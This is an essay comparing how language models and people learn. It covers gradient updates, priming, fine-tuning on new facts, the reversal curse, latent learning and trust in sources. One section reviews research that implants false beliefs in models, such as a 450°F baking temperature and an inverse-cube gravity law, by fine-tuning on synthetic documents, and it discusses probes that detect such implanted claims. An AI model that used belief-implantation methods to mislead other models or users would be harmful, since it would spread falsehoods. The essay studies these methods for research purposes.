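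His example is a study of how Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, predicts where a line of text will break. This is ordinary next-token prediction, because a line break is a token. The researchers found that the network represented quantities, such as the number of characters so far, as positions along a spiral in a six-dimensional space, and compared them by something like rotating the spiral. It could have relied on how often a break follows a particular word ending, and the method it used would have been hard to guess from the training objective.

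Alexander is right that we cannot conclude that a model has no task goals just because it was trained to predict text. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more cautiously that prediction profoundly shapes a model's output, but that we don't know whether the model actually functions by predicting. Nor can we conclude from its training that a model does have goals, since evolution produced both the monk, who has goals, and oysters, which presumably don't. To find out whether a model has a task goal, we have to look at what it does, such as whether it corrects itself. Even a model with many task goals might have no control over what it learns.

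### Does the brain learn by predicting?

The middle level of Alexander's comparison depends on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives and adjusts its model of the world. Alexander calls this a very close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. The finding that infants picked out "bidaku" from a stream of syllables fits the theory, but it also fits other theories in which people keep track of which sounds go together.

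Sutton partly agrees with this. In the interview with Patel, he listed prediction, along with trial and error, among the basic ways animals learn. He also wants artificial agents to learn a "transition model", a set of beliefs about what will happen if they do something, from everything they observe as well as from reward. But what an animal senses depends partly on what it does. The student sees a different page if she turns to the index, whereas a network in pretraining gets the same next token whatever it predicts. The comparison with the brain therefore holds for how errors change the learner but not for how the learner gets its data, which is where a learning goal would make a difference.

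Sutton also thinks that a network that predicts text only imitates people, who have a model of the world, because text records what people said about the world. Patel and Alexander think the network acquires its own world model. This seems more plausible, since knowing how antibiotics work helps to predict the text of a chapter about them. But a network can also predict well by copying patterns of human reasoning, so it may not develop a mind like a person's even if it learns in a similar way.

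A brain-scanning experiment gives the comparison some support. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults learn Brocanto2, an artificial language with a tiny vocabulary for describing the pieces and moves of a board game. On each of seven days, participants heard phrases and sentences, judged whether they were grammatical, and then saw a tick or a cross. Nobody explained the rules. The researchers scanned participants' brains on the first day and tested participants on 144 new items, without feedback, on the last.

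They also trained small networks with the same two-layer design on the language. One learned to predict the next token in grammatical sentences, another learned from correct answers to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a third learned to do both. All three learned well. Of the sentences the prediction network generated, 91 percent were both new and grammatical. The network trained only to label sentences judged every test sentence correctly, while the people's average accuracy peaked at 79 percent.

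To compare a network with a brain, the researchers measured how differently each one represented every pair of items, then checked whether pairs far apart in one were also far apart in the other. The prediction network explained the largest share of the brain patterns that the other networks could not, even though the people had been doing the feedback network's task. A network trained with rewards instead of correct answers reached about 96 percent accuracy, but its representations showed no significant match with the brain.

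Feedback was more useful for explaining why some people learned better than others. Predictions of people's final test scores based only on their early answers correlated with the real scores at 0.27. Adding the brain activity that the feedback network captured raised the correlation to 0.43. Adding the activity that the prediction network captured made no significant difference.

Yang and colleagues warn that prediction could be a by-product of learning a language rather than what drives it. Their results do not show that prediction is necessary or sufficient for learning, and the researchers did not set out to test predictive coding itself. The language was small and artificial, and the scans covered only the first day. The prediction network was also trained only on grammatical sentences and without feedback, while the people heard many wrong ones. When the researchers retrained the feedback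 network from new random weights, the brain areas it matched changed considerably.

The people in this study had the task goal of judging the sentences correctly, but their brain activity still most resembled a network that had only learned to predict. So resembling a predictor does not rule out having goals. The study cannot show what a learning goal would have added, because the experimenters chose every sentence that people heard.

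### Learning to pursue goals

Sutton would leave school out of a theory of learning. He told Patel that squirrels don't go to school and that formal schooling is an exception even among humans. This leaves out a lot, because intentional learning is most important for the kind of knowledge that schools teach. The psychologist James McClelland took nearly the opposite view in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022). He wanted to know how a network could recognise an unsolved problem and work on it for weeks or years, as Newton and Darwin did. He argued that people can do this because they learn to use tools of thought that other people invented, such as logic and mathematics.

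One of McClelland's examples is a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. Four copies of a right-angled triangle with short sides $a$ and $b$ and long side $c$ fit in a square with sides of length $a+b$. One arrangement leaves two square gaps, with areas $a^2$ and $b^2$. Another, with a triangle in each corner, leaves one tilted square with area $c^2$. The triangles cover the same area both times, so $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. A reader follows this partly through the symbols and partly by imagining the triangles sliding around. McClelland wanted networks to learn from arguments that mix the two, and perhaps to see and move the diagrams.

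He thought that networks would need to do explicit goal-directed problem solving as well as read such arguments. This means representing a goal and its constraints, judging how well the current situation meets them, organising their efforts, trying again after failures, and extending their skills through practice and self-teaching.

McClelland illustrated this with a puzzle in which the solver has to put two crosses in every row, column and marked region of a grid, without any two crosses touching. In a region that is three cells long and one wide, the crosses must go at the two ends. If the region is vertical, those crosses are the only two allowed in its column, so every other cell in the column must stay empty. A solver who notices this may adopt the subgoal of marking every cell that cannot hold a cross, and can explain the method to someone else. McClelland suggested that networks start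 with everyday activities of this kind, such as baking cookies with someone. He also suspected that they would need a new architecture, because goal-directed behaviour in people depends on a control network in the frontal and parietal lobes.

McClelland proposed this without reporting an experiment to test it. In 2022 he wrote that networks still had trouble putting together an argument over several steps. Three years later, networks trained with reinforcement learning on top of text prediction were winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Working on problems does seem to have made networks better at pursuing task goals, as he hoped. But he also wanted networks to practise and teach themselves, and the scientists he took as examples found their own problems, so a network would need learning goals to do these things.

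### Who decides what the model should learn

According to Patel, evolution made agents that pursue rewards and can choose when to imitate others. Developers instead made a pure imitator first, then used reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent with goals. But developers choose what the model practices. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. A model in such an environment may pursue the goal of a correct spreadsheet, but it did not decide that spreadsheets were worth learning.

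Sutton has since emphasized this gap more. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a talk at MIT in which he played a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. He narrated the baby's actions as a series of questions, such as whether it could get a toy to make its sound again. He argued that an intelligent agent has to set itself problems like these because nobody can build them all in beforehand.

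In Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), a feature of the agent's experience, such as a sound, gives rise to a problem, such as making the sound happen again. By solving the problem, the agent gains an "option", a way of behaving that it can reuse, and then learns what the option leads to. The problem is a learning goal in a modest sense, since it determines what the agent practises, but the whole process still serves a reward that the agent did not choose. Like Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's architecture, OaK is mostly a plan. Sutton said he could not show large-scale examples, chiefly because networks cannot yet learn continually without forgetting or losing their ability to learn.

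Sutton has also narrowed his criticism of language models. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he now criticizes "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output while it runs. He says discovery requires producing variations, testing them and keeping the ones that work. He credits several systems with doing this, including AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming, where a proof checker or a test can show whether an attempt succeeded. Claude Code is built on a language model, so Sutton evidently accepts that such a model can be part of a system that pursues a goal.

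Sutton founded a company called Oak Lab in July 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). He and his co-founder Khurram Javed, a former student of his, discussed their plans on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They now have a commercial reason to stress what language models lack, but Javed raised a problem that does not depend on their design. Many laboratories train models on synthetic data, which programs generate, and the host suggested that this could make training independent of people. Javed replied that people currently decide which synthetic data is good. The host thought that the loss would show which data helped. Javed then asked who would generate the data if all the engineers went on vacation, since a person still has to decide what to generate.

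His question is a good test for a learning goal, whether or not prediction counts as a goal. If the training program would continue with the same data regardless of what the model had failed to learn, only the engineers' goals direct the learning. A model that noticed what it could not do and found suitable exercises without the engineers' help would pass the test, even though they had built it.

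## Do a network's existing beliefs shape what it takes from new data?

A network uses what it learned earlier to process each new text, like the student with her biology chapter. Researchers often call what a network has learned its "beliefs". In this sense, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and reasons from it across many kinds of question, whether or not it is conscious.

### What goes into a training step

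Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$, known as a logit. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the token that actually comes next is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

To see how the loss depends on one score, differentiate it. The sum contributes $p_i$, and the first term contributes −1 for the actual token and nothing for the others. So

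$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for every other token. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same one-token case. The gradient at the output is simply the prediction minus the outcome.

Suppose a text begins "Antibiotics do not work against", and there are only three possible continuations. The table shows the gradient for each continuation's score, and the new probabilities if we subtract its gradient from each score. Real training steps are much smaller and change the weights, which in turn changes the scores.

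| Token | Probability before | Gradient if "viruses" appears | Probability after | Gradient if "bacteria" appears | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| viruses | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.788 | 0.7 | 0.459 |
| fungi | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.137 | 0.2 | 0.216 |
| bacteria | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | −0.9 | 0.325 |

The network changes little when the likely token appears, but the unlikely token's probability more than triples when it appears. The update is largest where a well-informed reader would be most suspicious. For example, a textbook that says antibiotics don't work against bacteria probably contains a misprint.

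The gradient for the weights follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)\,\nabla_\theta z_i.$$

Earlier learning determines both what the network predicts and how strongly each score responds to each weight. Neither factor represents a goal or a decision to accept a claim in the text. For example, after "Flat-earthers believe that the Earth is", a good model gives "flat" a high probability and barely changes when the word appears, whatever it would answer if asked about the Earth's shape.

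A step on one text also changes predictions about others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for the effect of training on text $x$ on the predictions for another text $x'$:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, (p - o).$$

The last factor is the error from the table. $K$ measures how much the scores for the two texts depend on the same weights, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. So the network's existing organisation helps determine which predictions a new sentence changes.

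### Surprising text spreads further

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the influence of a single odd text can spread. The researchers used a language model to write 1,320 short texts, each with one of twelve keywords naming a colour, place, job or food. One text claims that hurricanes are popular gathering places because of the cold air in their centre, and that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers added one text at a time to otherwise ordinary training, for 20 to 40 steps, and then tested the model on unrelated sentences. After training on the vermilion text, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

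They called this effect priming and scored it as

$$S = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated prompt})}.$$

A score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as likely on average, though it can still be unlikely. Of eight measurements taken before training, the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text best predicted the score. Texts tended to cause priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in three model families and appeared after as few as three presentations, spaced 20 steps apart.

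The larger gradient for unexpected tokens can't fully explain this. A keyword with a probability of 0.1 has an error of 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.001 has an error of 0.999, so the first step is hardly any larger for the less likely keyword. Learning that keyword requires a larger change in total, so Sun and colleagues checked whether priming rose along with memorisation during the first five steps. It did in PaLM 2, a Google model, but not in Llama or Gemma, and the mechanism remains unexplained.

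They have better evidence that low probability is a cause of the spread. They took the 48 texts that had caused the most priming and rewrote them so that intermediate ideas led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two models, which still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming more than simple rewording or adding the text's logical consequences did. The rewriting changed more than the keyword's probability, but the comparison with other rewrites makes it less likely that extra text alone caused the drop.

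A student who read the same passage might remember vermilion because it was so strange, but she would be unlikely to start using the word for polluted water. Surprise affects both learners, but the student can associate the odd claim only with the passage where she read it.

### Facts that are new to the model

Even ordinary new facts can be hard for a model to learn. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, finetuned PaLM 2 on questions and answers about real people, places and works. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer in repeated attempts with different example questions in the prompt. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, even though its errors on them were larger at the start. This is probably because a known answer needs only a small increase in probability,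 while an unknown one has to become more probable than the wrong answers the model currently favors.

Once it had learned the new facts, the model did worse on other questions. Across training sets with different mixtures, Gekhman and colleagues could predict test accuracy, in percent, quite well with

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the training set. By this formula, learning a set of known facts gives an accuracy of about 44 percent, and learning a set of unknown ones about 29 percent. If the researchers stopped training early, before the model had learned many of the unknown facts, those facts did little harm.

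*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

They then tested what determines which old facts a model forgets. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, training on the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the codes reduced it by no more than four. With 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the loss rose with resemblance, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. If the losses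 came only from limited capacity, the codes should have reduced accuracy as much as the names did.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links each subject to an answer. After one step on a new fact, the score of an answer $y$ for an old subject changes by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \rho.$$

Here $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors for answer $y$ and the new fact's answer, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's prediction, and $\rho$ is the overlap between the network's representations of the two subjects. The difference $u_a - \bar{u}$ is the outcome minus the prediction, which is the gradient from the table with its sign reversed. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the network's answer for Milan towards Greece because the network represents the two names similarly. The model is a simplification,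 but it predicts the right order of losses.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage from 15 points to about two by adding a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model. The penalty protects existing beliefs, which the ordinary loss does not. But it protects mistaken predictions as well as correct ones, so it is more like stubbornness than judgement about which beliefs to keep.

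### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

A model may repeat a new claim without using it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested whether models integrate false claims more fully than that. The researchers used 24 claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, they finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that presented the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

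The researchers measured the depth of a belief in three ways. To test how far it generalised, they gave the model tasks such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test its robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, or had another model argue with it. They also used probes, simple classifiers meant to separate true from false statements based on the network's internal activity.

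Plausible claims usually passed the first two kinds of test. Belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge was weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. The probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted how well the training worked, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. Models typically came to believe the more plausible claims with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in the least plausible claims continued to strengthen with more.

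The probe results were more mixed. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes, in a smaller model, to detect any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These detected most of the implanted claims but not the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that a detectable difference need not mean the model disbelieves a claim, because the probes may also pick up quirks of the synthetic documents.

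How deeply a model holds a claim therefore depends heavily on how well the claim fits the model's earlier knowledge. This may happen without the model evaluating the claim, even though it resembles a sceptical reader's resistance. The inverse square law is connected to many other things a model has learned to predict, such as the orbits of planets. Training on documents about an inverse cube law may change the model's answer to a direct question but leave much of that other knowledge intact.

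Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers of a network as it produced an answer. After finetuning on one false claim, these words no longer surfaced for that claim but still surfaced for other false claims. The effect on the model's recognition of falsehood was only partly local, because the same finetuning also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

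### Learning which sources to rely on

People also consider a claim's source when deciding whether to believe it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no one, and this made no difference to belief. Adding a notice at the top of each document, explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, weakened belief in only the least plausible claims.

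But nothing else in that training showed the model that such documents were unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave a model this kind of evidence in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Separate definitions linked each alias to a person, and every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters.

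In stage one, definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the questions and answers in the training data. If such a definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, xyz was also a queen in the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag disagreed with the answers, so an alias linked to Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. In stage two, the model was trained only on definitions, which linked new aliases to new people. In the main comparison, half of these had the reliable tag and half had the unreliable one. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new people and scored its answers as if all the definitions were true, whichever tag they had.

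The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant over 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases. The gap was larger when they asked directly who an alias stood for. The training loss on the definitions was nearly identical for both tags, so the model had apparently learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in stage one changed what the model learned from similar text in stage two.

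They also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When a tag was right only half the time, the model no longer distinguished definitions by tag. When it was right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether an individual definition agreed with the answers. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. It was clearest when the person's name came last, which fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

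One proposed mechanism concerns the directions of the gradients. A small step on a definition $d$ changes the loss on a question $q$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_d.$$

If the gradient for a definition points in a similar direction to the gradient for its questions, learning the definition also improves the answers. After stage one, but before any training on the new definitions, these gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Training in small batches may encourage such alignment. The effect weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when each step used all the data, but the model also lost much of its general performance, so it is hard to tell whether batch size matters because it affects alignment.

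Alternatively, the network may store definitions from the two tags differently and learn to retrieve the useful ones. Probes of the network's activity during a question could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, at least with the standard word order. So the network probably doesn't look up the tag first and then use or ignore the definition accordingly. More loosely, the tags may come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly suggests that a model may infer a source's reliability as an explanation for its training data.

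None of these accounts is complete. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a third, unfamiliar tag in stage two, the model did better on the direct questions with that tag than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this result, and it makes "trust" a generous description. The data were also artificial, with sources far more consistent than most websites. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn to take more from some sources than from others without anyone programming it to.

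### Weighing a claim

Bayes' rule shows how prior belief and reliability would ideally combine. Suppose the student gives a yes-or-no claim a probability of 10 percent, and a book that is right nine times out of ten says it is true. The odds become

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1,$$

so she should now think it 50 percent likely. If the book were right only half the time, she should stay at 10 percent. A gradient step has no separate term for the book's reliability. The network can respond to it only if earlier training has changed its predictions or its gradients, as it did with the tags.

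What a network learns about reliability can also be hard to adjust. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), small networks learned to solve numerical problems using descriptions that were correct at a fixed rate. They gave the descriptions about the right weight for that rate, but kept roughly the same weight when the rate changed, because nothing in the descriptions revealed the change.

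Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't always solve this. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen on multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Both models shifted substantially towards the hint even when the prompt said that its source was never right, or was right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. A careful reader would rule out whatever the first source suggested and ignore the second. This suggests that models can be poor at discounting a bad source in a prompt, but it doesn't show what happens in training.

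People also reason imperfectly, as the children who dismissed the passage about harmless germs showed. But a person can leave a claim undecided until she has checked it, and remember in the meantime that somebody made it. The models in Slocum and colleagues' experiment had part of this ability, since they easily recognised that the documents with warning notices were false when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Training on the same documents changed the models' beliefs anyway, because predicting the next token did not require them to check.

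## Why do models use what they read in a prompt more flexibly than what they were trained on?

A language model can often draw conclusions from a sentence in its prompt that it can't draw after training on the same sentence. The clearest case is a fact that the model learns in one order and has to recall in reverse.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on sentences about invented celebrities. Thirty facts, each in 30 wordings, put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." When a new question gave the description, the model answered with the right name 96.7 percent of the time. When the question gave the name, it produced the right description 0.1 percent of the time. For another 30 facts, which put the name first, accuracy was 50 percent in the trained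 direction and zero in the other. In the reversed direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training it on other celebrities in both orders didn't help.

Yet the same model reversed every fact correctly when the fact was in its prompt. It could reverse a statement, but training on the statement had not taught it the reverse.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient step is "myopic". If a sentence puts the name $A$ before the description $B$, the loss includes $-\log p(B \mid A)$, so training makes the description more likely after the name. The loss has no term for the probability of the name given the description, which is what the reverse question needs. Someone who reasoned perfectly about probabilities could work it out from Bayes' rule:

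$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_{A'} P(B \mid A')\,P(A')}.$$

Suppose there are a thousand equally likely names, and the description has a probability of 0.97 after Hawthorne's name and 0.00001 after each of the others. Then the probability of Hawthorne given the description is 0.97 / (0.97 + 999 × 0.00001), or about 0.99. The network has learned enough to calculate this in principle, but the calculation requires a sum over every name, which a gradient step doesn't carry out.

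People also find backward recall harder, such as reciting the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which learning something in one direction gives no help at all with the other.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Newer models do much better. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74 percent when the question reversed it. When GPT-5 reasoned first, the gap narrowed from nine points to two.

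Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in a multiple-choice format. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model given the possible names can check each one in the direction it learned.

Many facts also appear on the web in both orders, so better scores on Wikipedia facts don't show that learning one order now teaches the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used facts that their models could not have seen before, and ordinary next-token training still led to almost no correct reversals. Hiding some words of a sentence and training the model to restore them worked better, raising accuracy on reversed celebrity facts to 45 percent with Gemma 3, a small Google model. If they never hid the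 name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy stayed at zero. Even in the successful models, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if the network had stored two separate facts.

An earlier remedy also supplied the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text running both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

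Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, managed without any reversed facts. They added sentences that say nothing new, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and a model with a billion weights then answered up to 50 percent of reverse questions, compared with almost none before. To see how this might work, picture the knowledge of a very simple network as a table of scores, with a column for the person in the question and a row for the person in the answer. For Alice and her husband Bob, the table is

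$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 at the lower left leads from Alice to Bob, which is the trained fact. The 1s on the diagonal come from the added sentences, which lead from each person back to the same person. The untrained step from Bob to Alice is $x$. In such a network, gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of complexity. Here, for $x$ between 0 and 1, it equals

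$$\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2},$$

which is smallest when $x = 1$, so the network fills in the reverse. Without the added sentences, the diagonal is zero and the norm is $1 + |x|$, so $x$ stays at zero. The reversal curse therefore depends on the training data as well as on next-token prediction.

A model also shouldn't reverse every statement it reads. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, it doesn't follow from "every dog is a mammal" that every mammal is a dog.

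### The same documents in training and in the prompt

Reversal is only one of the inferences a reader might make. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested several on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either finetuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it the same questions. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and very long prompts made the model do worse.

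Most of the material used nonsense words, so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. The richest set described a hierarchy of 110 categories in short, encyclopedia-style articles. In it, "gruds" stood for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. A model that learns that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should be able to conclude, by syllogism, that gruds are rony.

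In a third method, the researchers had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training documents, sometimes with all the documents in its prompt so that it could make connections between them. They then finetuned on these inferences together with the originals.

| Material | Ordinary finetuning | Documents in the prompt | Finetuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
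| Invented celebrities, 3,600 examples | Near zero on reversals | Near-perfect | About as good as the prompt |
| 100 nonsense comparisons, 10 examples of each | Weakest of the three | Somewhat better | Large improvement |
| Syllogisms, 69 examples | Somewhat above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Category hierarchy, 2,200 documents | Some success, even on reversals | Moderately better | Often better than the prompt |

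On the celebrity reversals, the finetuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names. It always favored names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the question. The test scored each name separately and did not list the options in the prompt, so the model could not easily check them one by one.

The third method helped even though the inferences it added contained no new facts. They followed from the documents, but the model could use them from its weights only after training on text that stated them. Lampinen and colleagues asked for rephrasings and logical consequences, and gave examples of reversals, so people still chose which kinds of inference would be useful, much as psychologists do when they set an orienting task.

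Finetuning did better on reversals in the category hierarchy, probably because the facts supported one another. If a model has learned that eagles have wings, it may connect eagles with birds even if it never saw the statement linking them in the required order. Other inferences were difficult both after finetuning and with the documents in the prompt. When the documents stated only which larger category a category belonged to, putting them in the prompt hardly helped the model infer other facts about it.

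The prompt's advantage also depends on the model and the material. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary finetuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model much less accurate at reversing facts in its prompt. And according to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), even the best models can't reliably use an entirely new pattern that appears only in the prompt.

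What a model learned in training can also keep it from following the prompt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on examples with the usual labels swapped, so that happy texts were labeled negative. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following the examples and keeping to the labels' usual meaning. On film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual meaning, while large ones often followed the examples.

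### Rats in a maze

Psychologists have studied a similar difference in animals. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett introduced the term "latent learning" for learning something that doesn't help with the present task but may help with a later one. Edward Tolman developed the idea in further work with rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes in a maze, but if it is hungry when it is put back in the maze, it hurries to the food.

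Tolman and Honzik's 1930 experiment shows that rats can learn a maze before they have a reason to use what they learn. Each rat ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and another found none until day 11. In Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the second group did as well as the first on day 12. One meal could hardly have taught them the whole route, so they had evidently learned the layout earlier.

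*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks mostly lack this ability and that the reversal curse is one example of a wider failure.

### Plato, Aristotle and the task cue

Their account divides a training example into three parts: some material $x$, a task cue $t$ and the output $f(x,t)$ that the cue calls for. The material might be "Plato taught Aristotle", the cue "Who did Plato teach?" and the output "Aristotle". Training on this example strengthens the route from that cue to that output. A different cue $t'$, such as "Who taught Aristotle?", calls for "Plato". Since $t'$ did not appear with this material, training did not push the weights to store the fact in a form that $t'$ would retrieve.

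| Question | "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt | The model saw the sentence only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three correct answers show that the model has learned the fact, since it can answer the first question from memory, and that it can reverse the fact when the sentence is in the prompt. But it can't combine these abilities to answer the second question from memory. Lampinen and colleagues expect this failure even if the model could have predicted, while reading the sentence, that someone might ask the second question.

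Under this account, a network can still go beyond what it has practised. It can learn a general skill and apply it to new material, or reach an answer through familiar associations instead. The account is only a sketch, because ordinary prose doesn't divide neatly into material, cues and outputs.

### Codes and mazes

To test the account, the researchers trained networks from scratch so that they could control all the training data. One network learned 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some documents listed a code's symbol pairs, and others showed a message before and after encoding. For certain codes, some pairs appeared in the lists but never in an encoded message.

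The network could recite those pairs from memory, and it could encode messages with them if the list was in its context. Without the list, its encoding accuracy was close to zero. Lack of attention is therefore an unlikely explanation, since the network had not ignored or forgotten the pairs.

A second network learned 20 kinds of relation among 1,000 invented things. Its training data included 19,800 facts in both directions and another 200 in only one. Despite so many examples of reversed facts, it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right.

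The maze test was closer to Tolman's. An agent moved through a grid of rooms, seeing only a small area around itself, and had to reach whichever object it was told to find. Each maze contained 20 objects. During training, the agent was sent to 15 of them and only passed the other five, often many times. One version of the agent learned from reward in 3,072 mazes, and another learned to copy the best routes in 100 mazes. Both also had to predict or reconstruct what they saw, so they could not ignore the five objects during training. Both were still much worse at reaching those five than at reaching the familiar goals.

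### What retrieval adds

The researchers then gave the networks a memory of individual past experiences, which psychologists call episodic memory in people. For each task, a retrieval system placed at least one relevant document or maze run in the network's context, usually among several irrelevant ones. They called the system an "oracle" because it always found something relevant.

With this help, the networks did very well on the codes and the reversed facts they had failed on before. The maze agents also improved considerably, but they still did far worse with the five untrained objects than with the others. Reaching an object takes a long series of correct moves, so remembering where it is is not enough. The agent that copied routes needed especially generous help, because it benefited only from past runs that started at or near its current position.

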